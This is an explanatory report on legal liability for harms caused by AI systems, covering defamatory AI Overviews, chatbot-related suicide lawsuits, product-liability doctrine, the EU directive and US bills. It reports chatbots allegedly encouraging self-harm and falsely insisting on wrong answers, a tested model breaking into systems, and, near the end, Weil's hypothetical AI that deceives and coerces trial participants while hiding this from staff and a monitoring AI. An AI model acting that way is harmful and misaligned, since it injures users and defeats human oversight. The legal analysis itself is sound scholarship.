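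Wolf River also has a better answer than Walters to what a careful company would have done. It says that none of the pages the Overview linked to contained the accusation, and Google's software could have checked this. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* describes a May 2026 preprint that ran this kind of check on 98,020 claims in AI Overviews. The preprint found that 11% lacked support in the cited pages. About 4% contradicted the pages, and the other 7% did not appear in the text the researchers could retrieve, which was sometimes incomplete. Most of these errors are probably harmless. But a company could run the same check on the small share of claims that accuse a named person or business of wrongdoing, and hold back those the cited pages did not support.

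### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 usually gives American internet companies strong protection against defamation claims. Under it, a court may not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook.

Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for information that it helped to create or develop. A chatbot's answer is normally new text, written by the company's own system in reply to a question. Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. Neither Google, when it asked Judge Adams to dismiss Starbuck's claim, nor OpenAI, in its defence against Walters, relied on Section 230, so neither judge had to rule on it. Companies have raised a free-speech defence instead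 in some lawsuits over chatbots and suicide.

AI companies do have an argument for protection. A model learns from text that other people wrote, and a search engine generally keeps its protection when it displays a short extract from a libellous page. A court might also protect an AI summary that accurately repeated the same libel, because it would do much the same thing in different words. A company whose system made up the accusation, as Wolf River says Google's did, cannot rely on this argument.

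### Injunctions and data protection in Europe

The Munich Regional Court considered a similar distinction in 2026. In January, a Google search for a Munich publisher's name together with a German word for a scam had produced an AI Overview describing the company as known for dubious business practices. Google's system had confused the publisher with other companies. According to ASIS International, Google did not correct the error even after the publisher and another Munich company sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

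The court found that the Overview contained "independent, new, and substantive statements" (Ars Technica, quoted on Kip Currier's blog). Ordinary search results only link to claims by other people, whom a victim can ask for a correction, but only Google can correct an Overview. The court therefore held Google directly responsible and ordered it to stop. PPC Land reports that each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. The order is a temporary injunction, and Google announced in June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). A Hamburg court had made a similar order in September 2025 against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money.

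German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding anyone at fault, which avoids the American argument about what people at the company knew. But they generally require fault before awarding compensation. English law is stricter, because a claimant can get damages without proving fault. She must show serious harm to her reputation, and the publisher must then prove that the statement was true or establish another defence.

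Data-protection law offers a separate route. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have errors corrected. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data-protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private individual. ChatGPT had told him he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb argued that a small warning about possible mistakes does not excuse a company from the duty to be accurate.

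Complaining to the regulator was easier for Holmen than suing for defamation, because he did not need to show that anyone else had seen the answer or that anyone at OpenAI was to blame for it. However, the regulator decides how hard to pursue the complaint. It can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, but a victim who wants compensation has to go to court and prove damage.

### False answers to the user

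Sometimes a chatbot's false statement harms the person who asked the question. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounts for bereaved travellers. It answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay.

In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 plus interest and fees. Negligence law does not usually compensate purely financial loss, but this case is an exception because an airline takes on responsibility for what it tells customers about its own fares. Air Canada appeared to argue that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal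 rejected this. The airline also pointed out that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

A Chinese court, the Hangzhou Internet Court, went the other way in a decision reported in January 2026. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university and got wrong information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued its developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that the chatbot could not make a binding promise on the company's behalf. It treated the chatbot as a service, not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. He lost because the company had displayed clear warnings and used standard techniques to improve accuracy, and because he had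 shown no actual loss.

Two differences between the cases help reconcile the rulings. Air Canada knew its own refund policy and could have tested the chatbot on it before putting it on the website, whereas no developer could check every fact about every university. Moffatt had also spent money because of the chatbot's answer, while Liang could not prove any loss.

### Accuracy or disclaimers

A company will spend money on accuracy only if a cheaper precaution does not protect it equally well. Suppose a search company's AI summaries falsely accuse 100 people of crimes every year, and each accusation costs the victim $100,000, for a total of $10m. A quarter of this harm occurs after the victim has complained. The company could take any of these measures:

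- A warning label, which costs nothing and which readers ignore.
- A filter that blocks an accusation once the victim complains. It costs $0.2m a year.
- Software that checks every accusation against the linked pages. It costs $2m a year and prevents 80% of the harm.

The table shows what the company would choose if every victim sued.

| Rule | Cheapest choice | Company's cost ($m a year) | Victims' losses before compensation ($m a year) |
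|---|---|---|---|
| A warning is a complete defence | Warning | 0 | 10.0 |
| Liability only for repeats after a complaint | Filter | 0.2 | 7.5 |
| Negligence, if the court expects the filter and the checks | Filter and checks | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Strict liability | Filter and checks | 3.7 | 1.5 |

Holding a company liable only when its chatbot repeats a false accusation gives it a reason to deal with complaints, but little reason to prevent the first accusation. Negligence works as well as strict liability here if the plaintiff persuades the court that reasonable care includes checking for false accusations, which Walters did not try to do.

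AEI, an American think tank, argues that Walters's defeat encourages other companies to reduce falsehoods, because OpenAI's efforts to do so helped it win. That is a fair reading of the judge's reasoning on negligence and actual malice. But she also ruled that ChatGPT's answer did not communicate a fact, partly because of the warnings, and that alone was enough to defeat the claim. Goldman observes that bringing such cases is pointless if disclaimers always have this effect. Google made a similar argument in Keene's case, saying that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers (Mealey's, 2026). The judge in that case found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had even appeared.

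Warnings have some value, and in the example they fail only because readers ignore them. A warning that made everyone check the answer, as Riehl did with ChatGPT's, would be the least burdensome precaution. Wolf River's customers cancelled their contracts instead of checking. A sensible court would ask what readers actually do with the answers. It would also be sceptical of a company that promotes its summaries as a quick way to get information and then argues that nobody should have believed them.

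Even strict liability will not make the company pay for the checks if few victims find out and sue, as with the robot accidents that nobody traced. A regulator could test a sample of summaries and catch false accusations that the victims have never seen.

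## Is an AI system a product, and what makes one defective?

Liang lost his case in Hangzhou partly because the court treated the chatbot as a service. Service providers, such as doctors and accountants, are generally liable only for carelessness, whereas product makers are liable for defects. If a chatbot is a product, an injured user can focus more on what is wrong with the software than on what its engineers did or knew.

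### Product or service?

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if people buy and use them in much the same way. Courts have mostly refused to include ideas and information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It contrasted them with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The court also suggested that faulty software might be a product.

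A chatbot gives information, like the book, but it is also a working tool, like the chart. American courts have faced the same difficulty with apps. Some treat a social media platform as a service, while others look at which part of it the claimant is complaining about. A Florida court, for example, treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product when a man hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. His complaint was about how the app worked, not about any idea it expressed.

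### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a cracked axle in one robot. The maker is liable for it even if its quality control was perfect. Such defects are rare in AI because copies of a model are normally identical, though a corrupted copy on one server might qualify. A design defect is present in every copy. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

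Most claims about AI concern design, and courts use two tests to decide whether a design is defective. The consumer expectations test asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The risk-utility test compares the design's risks with its benefits, usually by asking whether the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost.

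California courts generally reserve the expectations test for products that people can judge from everyday experience. Ordinary people can easily say what they expect of a car's brakes, but they have a much vaguer idea of how safe a chatbot should be. A parent could still argue that nobody expects a homework helper to encourage a child to harm himself. The test can also protect the maker of a product with a bad reputation, because the more people know about a chatbot's failings, the less safety they expect.

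### What would a safer chatbot look like?

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot, and an injured user's lawyers propose a safeguard that ends any conversation showing signs of a crisis and gives the number of a helpline. It costs $4m a year to run. It also interrupts 2 million harmless conversations a year by mistake, which costs users $5 of enjoyment or usefulness each time. The total burden is

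$4m + (2m × $5) = $14m

If the court values each death or serious injury at $10m, and the safeguard would prevent three a year, the safeguard is worth $30m a year and the chatbot is defective without it. If the safeguard would prevent only one, it is worth $10m a year and the chatbot is not defective for lacking it.

An outside expert can hardly tell whether the right number is one or three. The company could rerun its stored conversations on a version with the safeguard and see what changes, repeating each one many times because a chatbot's answers vary. The claimant would need a court order to get the same data.

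The easiest alternative design to prove may be another version of the same chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, within days because it flattered users too much. That October the company reported that a newer model gave about half as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. However, courts judge a design by what was possible at its release, so OpenAI can argue that nobody knew how to build the newer model when GPT-4o came out in 2024. American federal courts do not let a jury treat a later improvement as proof of a defect, although a claimant may use it if the company denies that the improvement was feasible. California's state courts do allow it as evidence of a defect in strict product liability claims.

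States also differ on who has to prove what. Under the Restatement, the claimant must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in 2015. California goes further. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant there has only had to show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. If nobody can establish whether the safeguard would prevent one injury or three, the victim loses under the Restatement, but the company loses in California, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending.

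### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots imitate celebrities and fictional people. He had become attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the app's developer, Character Technologies.

On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. Some of them concerned what the chatbots had written, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide. Others concerned the app itself, which allegedly did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from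 defects in the app rather than from the ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects.

Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point about the characters' human mannerisms, since a way of speaking is both a design choice and a form of expression. His objection is weaker for age checks, which work the same way whatever the characters say. Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the Constitution bars the government from requiring them. A month after Conway's order, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling concerned sexual material, so it leaves open whether a state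 could require age checks for chatbots in general.

Conway also allowed the claims against Google to continue. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and supplied specialised computing services, which could make it liable as the maker of a component. Goldman fears that anyone who lets others build on a model could then be strictly liable for the results, which would encourage developers to keep their models to themselves. The order is narrower, because it relied on Google's alleged part in integrating the model into the app. A developer that only sells access to a general-purpose model has a better defence.

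### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, including the right to hear what others say. Character Technologies argued that the lawsuit would violate its users' right to receive its chatbots' words. The strongest support for this argument, set out in AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, is that American courts have repeatedly dismissed lawsuits that blamed media companies for a suicide or a killing, ruling that the First Amendment protected the material.

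Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbots' output was speech. She drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI system decides which posts to remove. The Courthouse News headline *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) overstates the ruling, because Conway left the question open.

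Critics thought even this went too far. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, describes the judge's analysis as cursory. Goldman thinks it obvious that strings of words are speech, and says the real question is whose speech they are. He is probably right about that, but calling the output speech would not end the case. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself, and rejected her free-speech defence. A chatbot's private, tailored replies to one vulnerable person resemble her messages more than they resemble a song or film released to the public. A free-speech defence is stronger against demands that would change what the chatbot tells everyone else.

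No higher court will rule on these questions in Garcia's case, because Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Conway's order does not bind other judges.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety testing to beat a rival to market.

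The complaint relies on strict product liability for defective design and inadequate warnings, on negligence, and on California's law against unfair business practices. Its most useful allegation for a risk-utility argument is that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation. If that is true, OpenAI had already paid for the expensive part of a safeguard, detecting the danger. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says Adam had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he broke its terms of use by bypassing its protections.

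Similar suits followed, including one over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family blames GPT-4o for his mental illness and suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). By June 2026 more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI, including one in which the state of Florida seeks to hold the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, 2026).

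In February 2026 a California judge granted a request to coordinate 12 of these suits, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). They now form the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* in San Francisco, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. The suits share allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman chose the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported.

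Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents some of the families, announced three more suits on 16 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental illness. The claimants in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, are alive and say that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic.

Some cases involve harm to people other than the user. In April 2026, OpenAI failed to halt a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). It is also fighting a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

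### When the victim's own act causes the death

In most product cases the machine injures someone directly, but here the victim's own act comes between the software and the death. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent decision that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for instance where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does, or caused a mental illness that took away the person's control.

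Garcia conceded that Character Technologies had no physical custody of her son. Conway instead found a duty in a Florida rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk they can control must take reasonable precautions against it. In California, OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. But those pastors were accused of failing to act, whereas the families say that ChatGPT actively made things worse.

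The families should find it easier to prove foreseeability than to prove that a different design would have saved a particular person. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to recognise suicidal users and direct them to help, so it foresaw that some users would be suicidal. On causation, OpenAI will argue that someone who had been suicidal for years might have died anyway, and that a determined user can get round any safeguard. The Habib family can answer the first argument better than the Raines can, if their account of their relative's health is accurate. The Raines' best evidence on the second is the conversation logs, which would show how much effort it took to get past the safeguards.

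A California jury can divide responsibility in a strict product liability case, much as the Florida jury in *Benavides* divided it between Tesla and the driver. OpenAI would then pay only part of the loss, but it would have to ask jurors to find the teenager who died responsible for the rest.

### The European directive

The European Union's new product liability directive expressly counts software as a product, and its introductory notes include AI systems, whether they run on the user's device or on the company's computers. The directive excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a replacement for the country's 1989 Product Liability Act in December 2025. A directive does not directly bind private companies, so victims in a country that misses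 the deadline depend on how broadly its courts can interpret the old law.

Courts may still have trouble separating a product from the information it provides. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a reader was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's notes likewise exclude information from what counts as a product. A chatbot's developer might argue that a harmful answer is also only information, but the better view is that a dangerous answer shows how the product performs, because producing answers is what the software does.

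Personal injury now includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. People in the position of Hill and Works could therefore claim for psychosis if a doctor had diagnosed it, but not for ordinary distress.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group the product is meant for, and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the notes, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

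The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. The company can try to rebut each presumption. In the helpline example, a European developer that refused a court order to hand over its test results would have to rebut the presumption that its system was defective.

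Whether the defence of undiscoverable defects works for AI depends on how a court describes the defect. Nobody may have been able to predict one particular answer, but everyone in the industry knows that chatbots sometimes encourage dangerous ideas. If the court treats that general tendency as the defect, the defence will hardly ever succeed. Courts must also consider what scientists learn while the manufacturer still controls the product. A company that hosts its own chatbot keeps that control after launch, so it cannot rely on what scientists knew at launch if they learned of the problem later.

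In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a company's proven fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

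### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would write product liability for AI into federal law. Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car and asks why parents should be able to sue the toy's maker but not the AI's (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025)).

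The definitions in section 3 make every AI system a product and define AI so broadly that they would cover much ordinary software. A system's "design" includes its training data and any unexpected skills or behaviours that appear in it, so a developer could not argue that nobody had designed the behaviour in question. "Harm" includes financial and reputational injury, so Wolf River Electric could sue over its cancelled contracts, and the retailer with the bad Christmas forecast could sue over its lost sales.

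Section 101 gives a claimant four ways to win against a developer:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- It did not take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Someone who alleges careless design must prove that a reasonable alternative existed, unless the design was "manifestly unreasonable". A jury may infer a defect without knowing exactly what it was if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident. A system that breaks a safety law counts as defective for the risks that law addresses, but obeying the law is not a complete defence. Developers need not warn of obvious risks, and the bill presumes that no risk is obvious to someone under 18.

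Under the fourth route, the developer is strictly liable even if it took "all possible care". The requirement to prove an alternative design refers only to the first route, so, read literally, the bill lets claimants avoid it by pleading the fourth. But they would still have to show that the system was unreasonably dangerous. The bill sets no test for that, so a judge might well consider alternative designs anyway.

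Under section 102, deployers are liable as developers only if they substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it and harm results. Under section 302, a deployer can also be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and may then try to recover the money from the developer. That would partly solve the judgment-proof problem and give deployers a reason to avoid developers who could not pay.

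Section 201 makes contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, which would help businesses in the "squeezed middle". Section 301 lets individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue in federal court. Section 303 gives them four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. Section 304 lets states keep stronger protections. Title IV requires foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States before offering their systems there.

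Section 501 applies the law to any suit filed after it takes effect, even if the harm happened earlier. This could compensate people who would get nothing under existing law, but it cannot make past products safer, and companies would probably challenge it as unfair.

The Senate referred the AI LEAD Act to its Judiciary Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) lists no progress since. The bill was still in committee in June 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

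The Trump administration's position on AI liability has been unclear. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that a December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI without addressing product liability. By October 2026 the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

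### The CLAIM Act and other drafts

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose AI agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties, such as the cyclist hit by the delivery robot, have the least protection from contracts and the least chance to avoid the risk. The draft is narrower than the AI LEAD Act, which covers AI systems of every kind. Trahan released it for discussion, and it is not yet a bill before Congress.

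Another discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill that treats the developer of a frontier model (one of the most advanced) as its manufacturer. The developer would stop counting as the manufacturer only if someone else altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. It could not argue in its defense that the model had acted on its own.

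### How strict is product liability?

Lawyers usually call product liability strict, which is accurate for manufacturing defects but not for design defects. To decide whether an alternative design was reasonable, a court compares its cost with the harm it would prevent. This is the Hand formula for negligence, applied to the product instead of the people who made it. The difference matters when a company has built the safest chatbot it could and the chatbot still injures someone. Strict liability would make the company liable, but the design-defect test might not.

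| Rule | What decides the case | Who bears the loss if no safer design was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether the company took reasonable care | Victim |
| Restatement design test | Whether the victim proves a reasonable alternative | Victim |
| California risk-utility test | Whether the company proves that benefits outweigh risks | Victim, if the company proves it |
| Consumer expectations test | Whether the product was less safe than ordinary users expect | Company, if users expected better |
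| European directive | Whether it was less safe than people are entitled to expect | Company, if people were entitled to better and the defect was discoverable |
| Strict liability without a defect | Whether the system caused the harm | Company |

Even the Restatement test helps victims more than negligence does in some ways. They don't have to prove what the developer's staff knew or who made the bad decision, and they can usually sue the seller as well as the maker. California's version goes further, because gaps in the evidence count against the company. Under either version, victims still bear the cost of injuries from a design that passes.

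A court could find a product too dangerous to sell in any form, even if the claimant cannot describe a safer version. The Restatement allows this where a design is manifestly unreasonable, and gives the example of a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. A claimant might make this argument about companion chatbots for young teenagers. She would have to persuade the court that they do so little good that no sensible company would offer them to children. Developers would answer that many lonely teenagers find the chatbots comforting, and courts have seldom condemned a whole kind of product.

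## Should AI companies pay for harm even when they took every care?

If a chatbot is as safe as anyone could have made it and still contributes to a death, most of the rules described so far would give the victim's family no compensation. But under long-established law, someone who blasts rock with dynamite, keeps a tiger or employs a courier may owe damages for an accident they could not reasonably have prevented. Supporters of strict liability for AI want the same rule for companies that build the most capable models.

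### Reservoirs and dynamite

The English rule comes from *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly, so the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected something on his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

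English judges have since kept the rule narrow. It protects neighbouring land and does not cover personal injury, so the cyclist hit by the delivery robot could not use it. In a 1994 case, Lord Goff thought it generally better for Parliament, rather than the courts, to impose strict liability on high-risk operations.

American judges developed a broader category of abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities, with blasting as the standard example. The second *Restatement of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for courts to weigh. The right-hand column shows how they apply to building and releasing the most capable AI models.

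| Factor | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Disputed, and different for each model |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Yes, if the model could help someone make a biological weapon |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Probably, since nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe |
| The activity is uncommon | Few companies build such models, but many people use them |
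| The activity is out of place where it happens | Hardly relevant to software |
| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed |

The third *Restatement* (2010) has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

Porcaro (2026) relies on the first condition in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, which he wrote after a model that OpenAI was testing broke into other organisations' systems. He argues that safeguards will always be imperfect, so some risk remains whatever the developer does. He concedes that courts have traditionally used the ultrahazardous category for injuries and damaged property, not for stolen data or lost money.

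The words "everyone involved" create a further difficulty, because a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a pathogen is involved and has not taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which makes a detailed case for negligence, points out that American courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things such as guns strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The category fits better when a model causes damage that no person wanted.

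Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous capabilities to spread until building models that have them is no longer uncommon. For now, whether the activity counts as uncommon depends on whether a court looks at training frontier models, which only a few companies do, or using them, which is common.

A legislature could settle the question itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a second model bill from the group, written for American states, would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous. The developer would be strictly liable if the model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1bn of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths need not come from a single event, so 100 separate suicides in one year would be enough if courts traced them to one company's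 frontier chatbots.

The bill still has to define a frontier model, partly by whether it could cause harm on this scale. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw such lines cleanly. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, is harder to classify. He thinks any sensible line would depend on how risky the release was and how good the reasons for it were, which a court would weigh in a negligence case anyway.

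### Tigers and horses

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares frontier AI with a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off your hand. The neighbour has to pay even if he took reasonable precautions. A tiger is in one respect a better comparison than dynamite, because an animal acts for itself. A court doesn't ask what the tiger intended, or whether its keeper could have predicted that particular bite.

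Keepers of domestic animals are strictly liable in fewer situations, usually when they knew that the animal had a dangerous tendency. The House of Lords went further in the English case *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), in which frightened horses broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one hit a car and badly injured the driver. The owners had not been careless, but the court held them liable, by three votes to two, because horses are known to behave like this when they panic.

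A chatbot is more like the horse than the tiger, because it is harmless nearly all the time but its developer knows that it sometimes behaves dangerously in particular circumstances, such as long conversations with a suicidal user. If judges or legislators applied the rule for horses to AI, a developer that ran its own chatbot would pay for most failures of a known kind, however hard it had tried to prevent them.

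The rule works less well when one company builds the system and another runs it, because it makes the animal's keeper liable. A breeder is not liable for what a horse does after he sells it. The grocery firm would therefore be liable for its delivery robot and the developer would not, even though only the developer can retrain the software.

### Employees

In 2020 the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed extending vicarious liability, which makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, to AI systems. A cyclist injured by a delivery robot would then have the same claim against the delivery firm as if its courier had been human.

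This kind of liability is strict only for the employer, since the employee must still have done something wrong. A court would have to decide whether the robot rode worse than a reasonable courier. If the robot had swerved as any careful rider would, the injured woman would get no compensation.

Ramakrishnan describes other cases that the analogy handles badly. In one, someone sends an AI agent to buy supplies for a party, and along the way it defrauds a stranger for reasons unrelated to the party. An employer generally isn't liable when an employee does something like that. In another, a user with a convincing story tricks a model into explaining how to make a chemical weapon. The model may have been as careful as a sensible person would be, but the developer neglected to monitor its users.

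These are good reasons not to replace negligence with the employer rule, but they don't rule out having both. Ramakrishnan objects that having both could distort a developer's choice of safeguards. A developer could train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or make users prove their identity before they can use a dangerous capability. If it has to pay for the model's own bad judgement, it has a reason to choose refusals even where identity checks would prevent more harm.

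### Weil's charge for near misses

Weil's full proposal combines strict liability with a charge for disasters that did not happen. He would also require developers to insure themselves.

The argument for strict liability is that a victim suing for negligence has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, adds that current law doesn't count "not building the system" as such a precaution. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take, and he thinks juries would treat a reckless AI release similarly. In one early case, *Walters*, the judge rejected the argument that OpenAI had been careless to release ChatGPT at all, because accepting it would amount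 to strict liability.

Strict liability alone does little about the worst disasters. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) observes that a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the developer or even stop the courts from working, so nobody would collect the damages. He would therefore have courts impose punitive damages earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger.

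Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1tn disaster. The expected harm is

$1tn ÷ 10,000 = $100m

No later lawsuit could collect this for the disaster itself, so a court would add $100m to the damages for the smaller accident.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that is supposed to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10m in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1tn catastrophe, because a system that deceives its supervisors might have waited for a bigger opportunity. That adds $2bn in punitive damages, or $20m for each participant.

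In reply to a comment on his summary, Weil limits such a charge to accidents where the most cost-effective further precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. This would exclude a robotaxi scraping a parked car.

The $100m in the first example is enough only if a warning accident is certain to happen. If just one such developer in ten has one, the average charge is $10m. Correcting for this takes the same multiplier as for accidents that nobody traces:

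$100m ÷ ⅒ = $1bn

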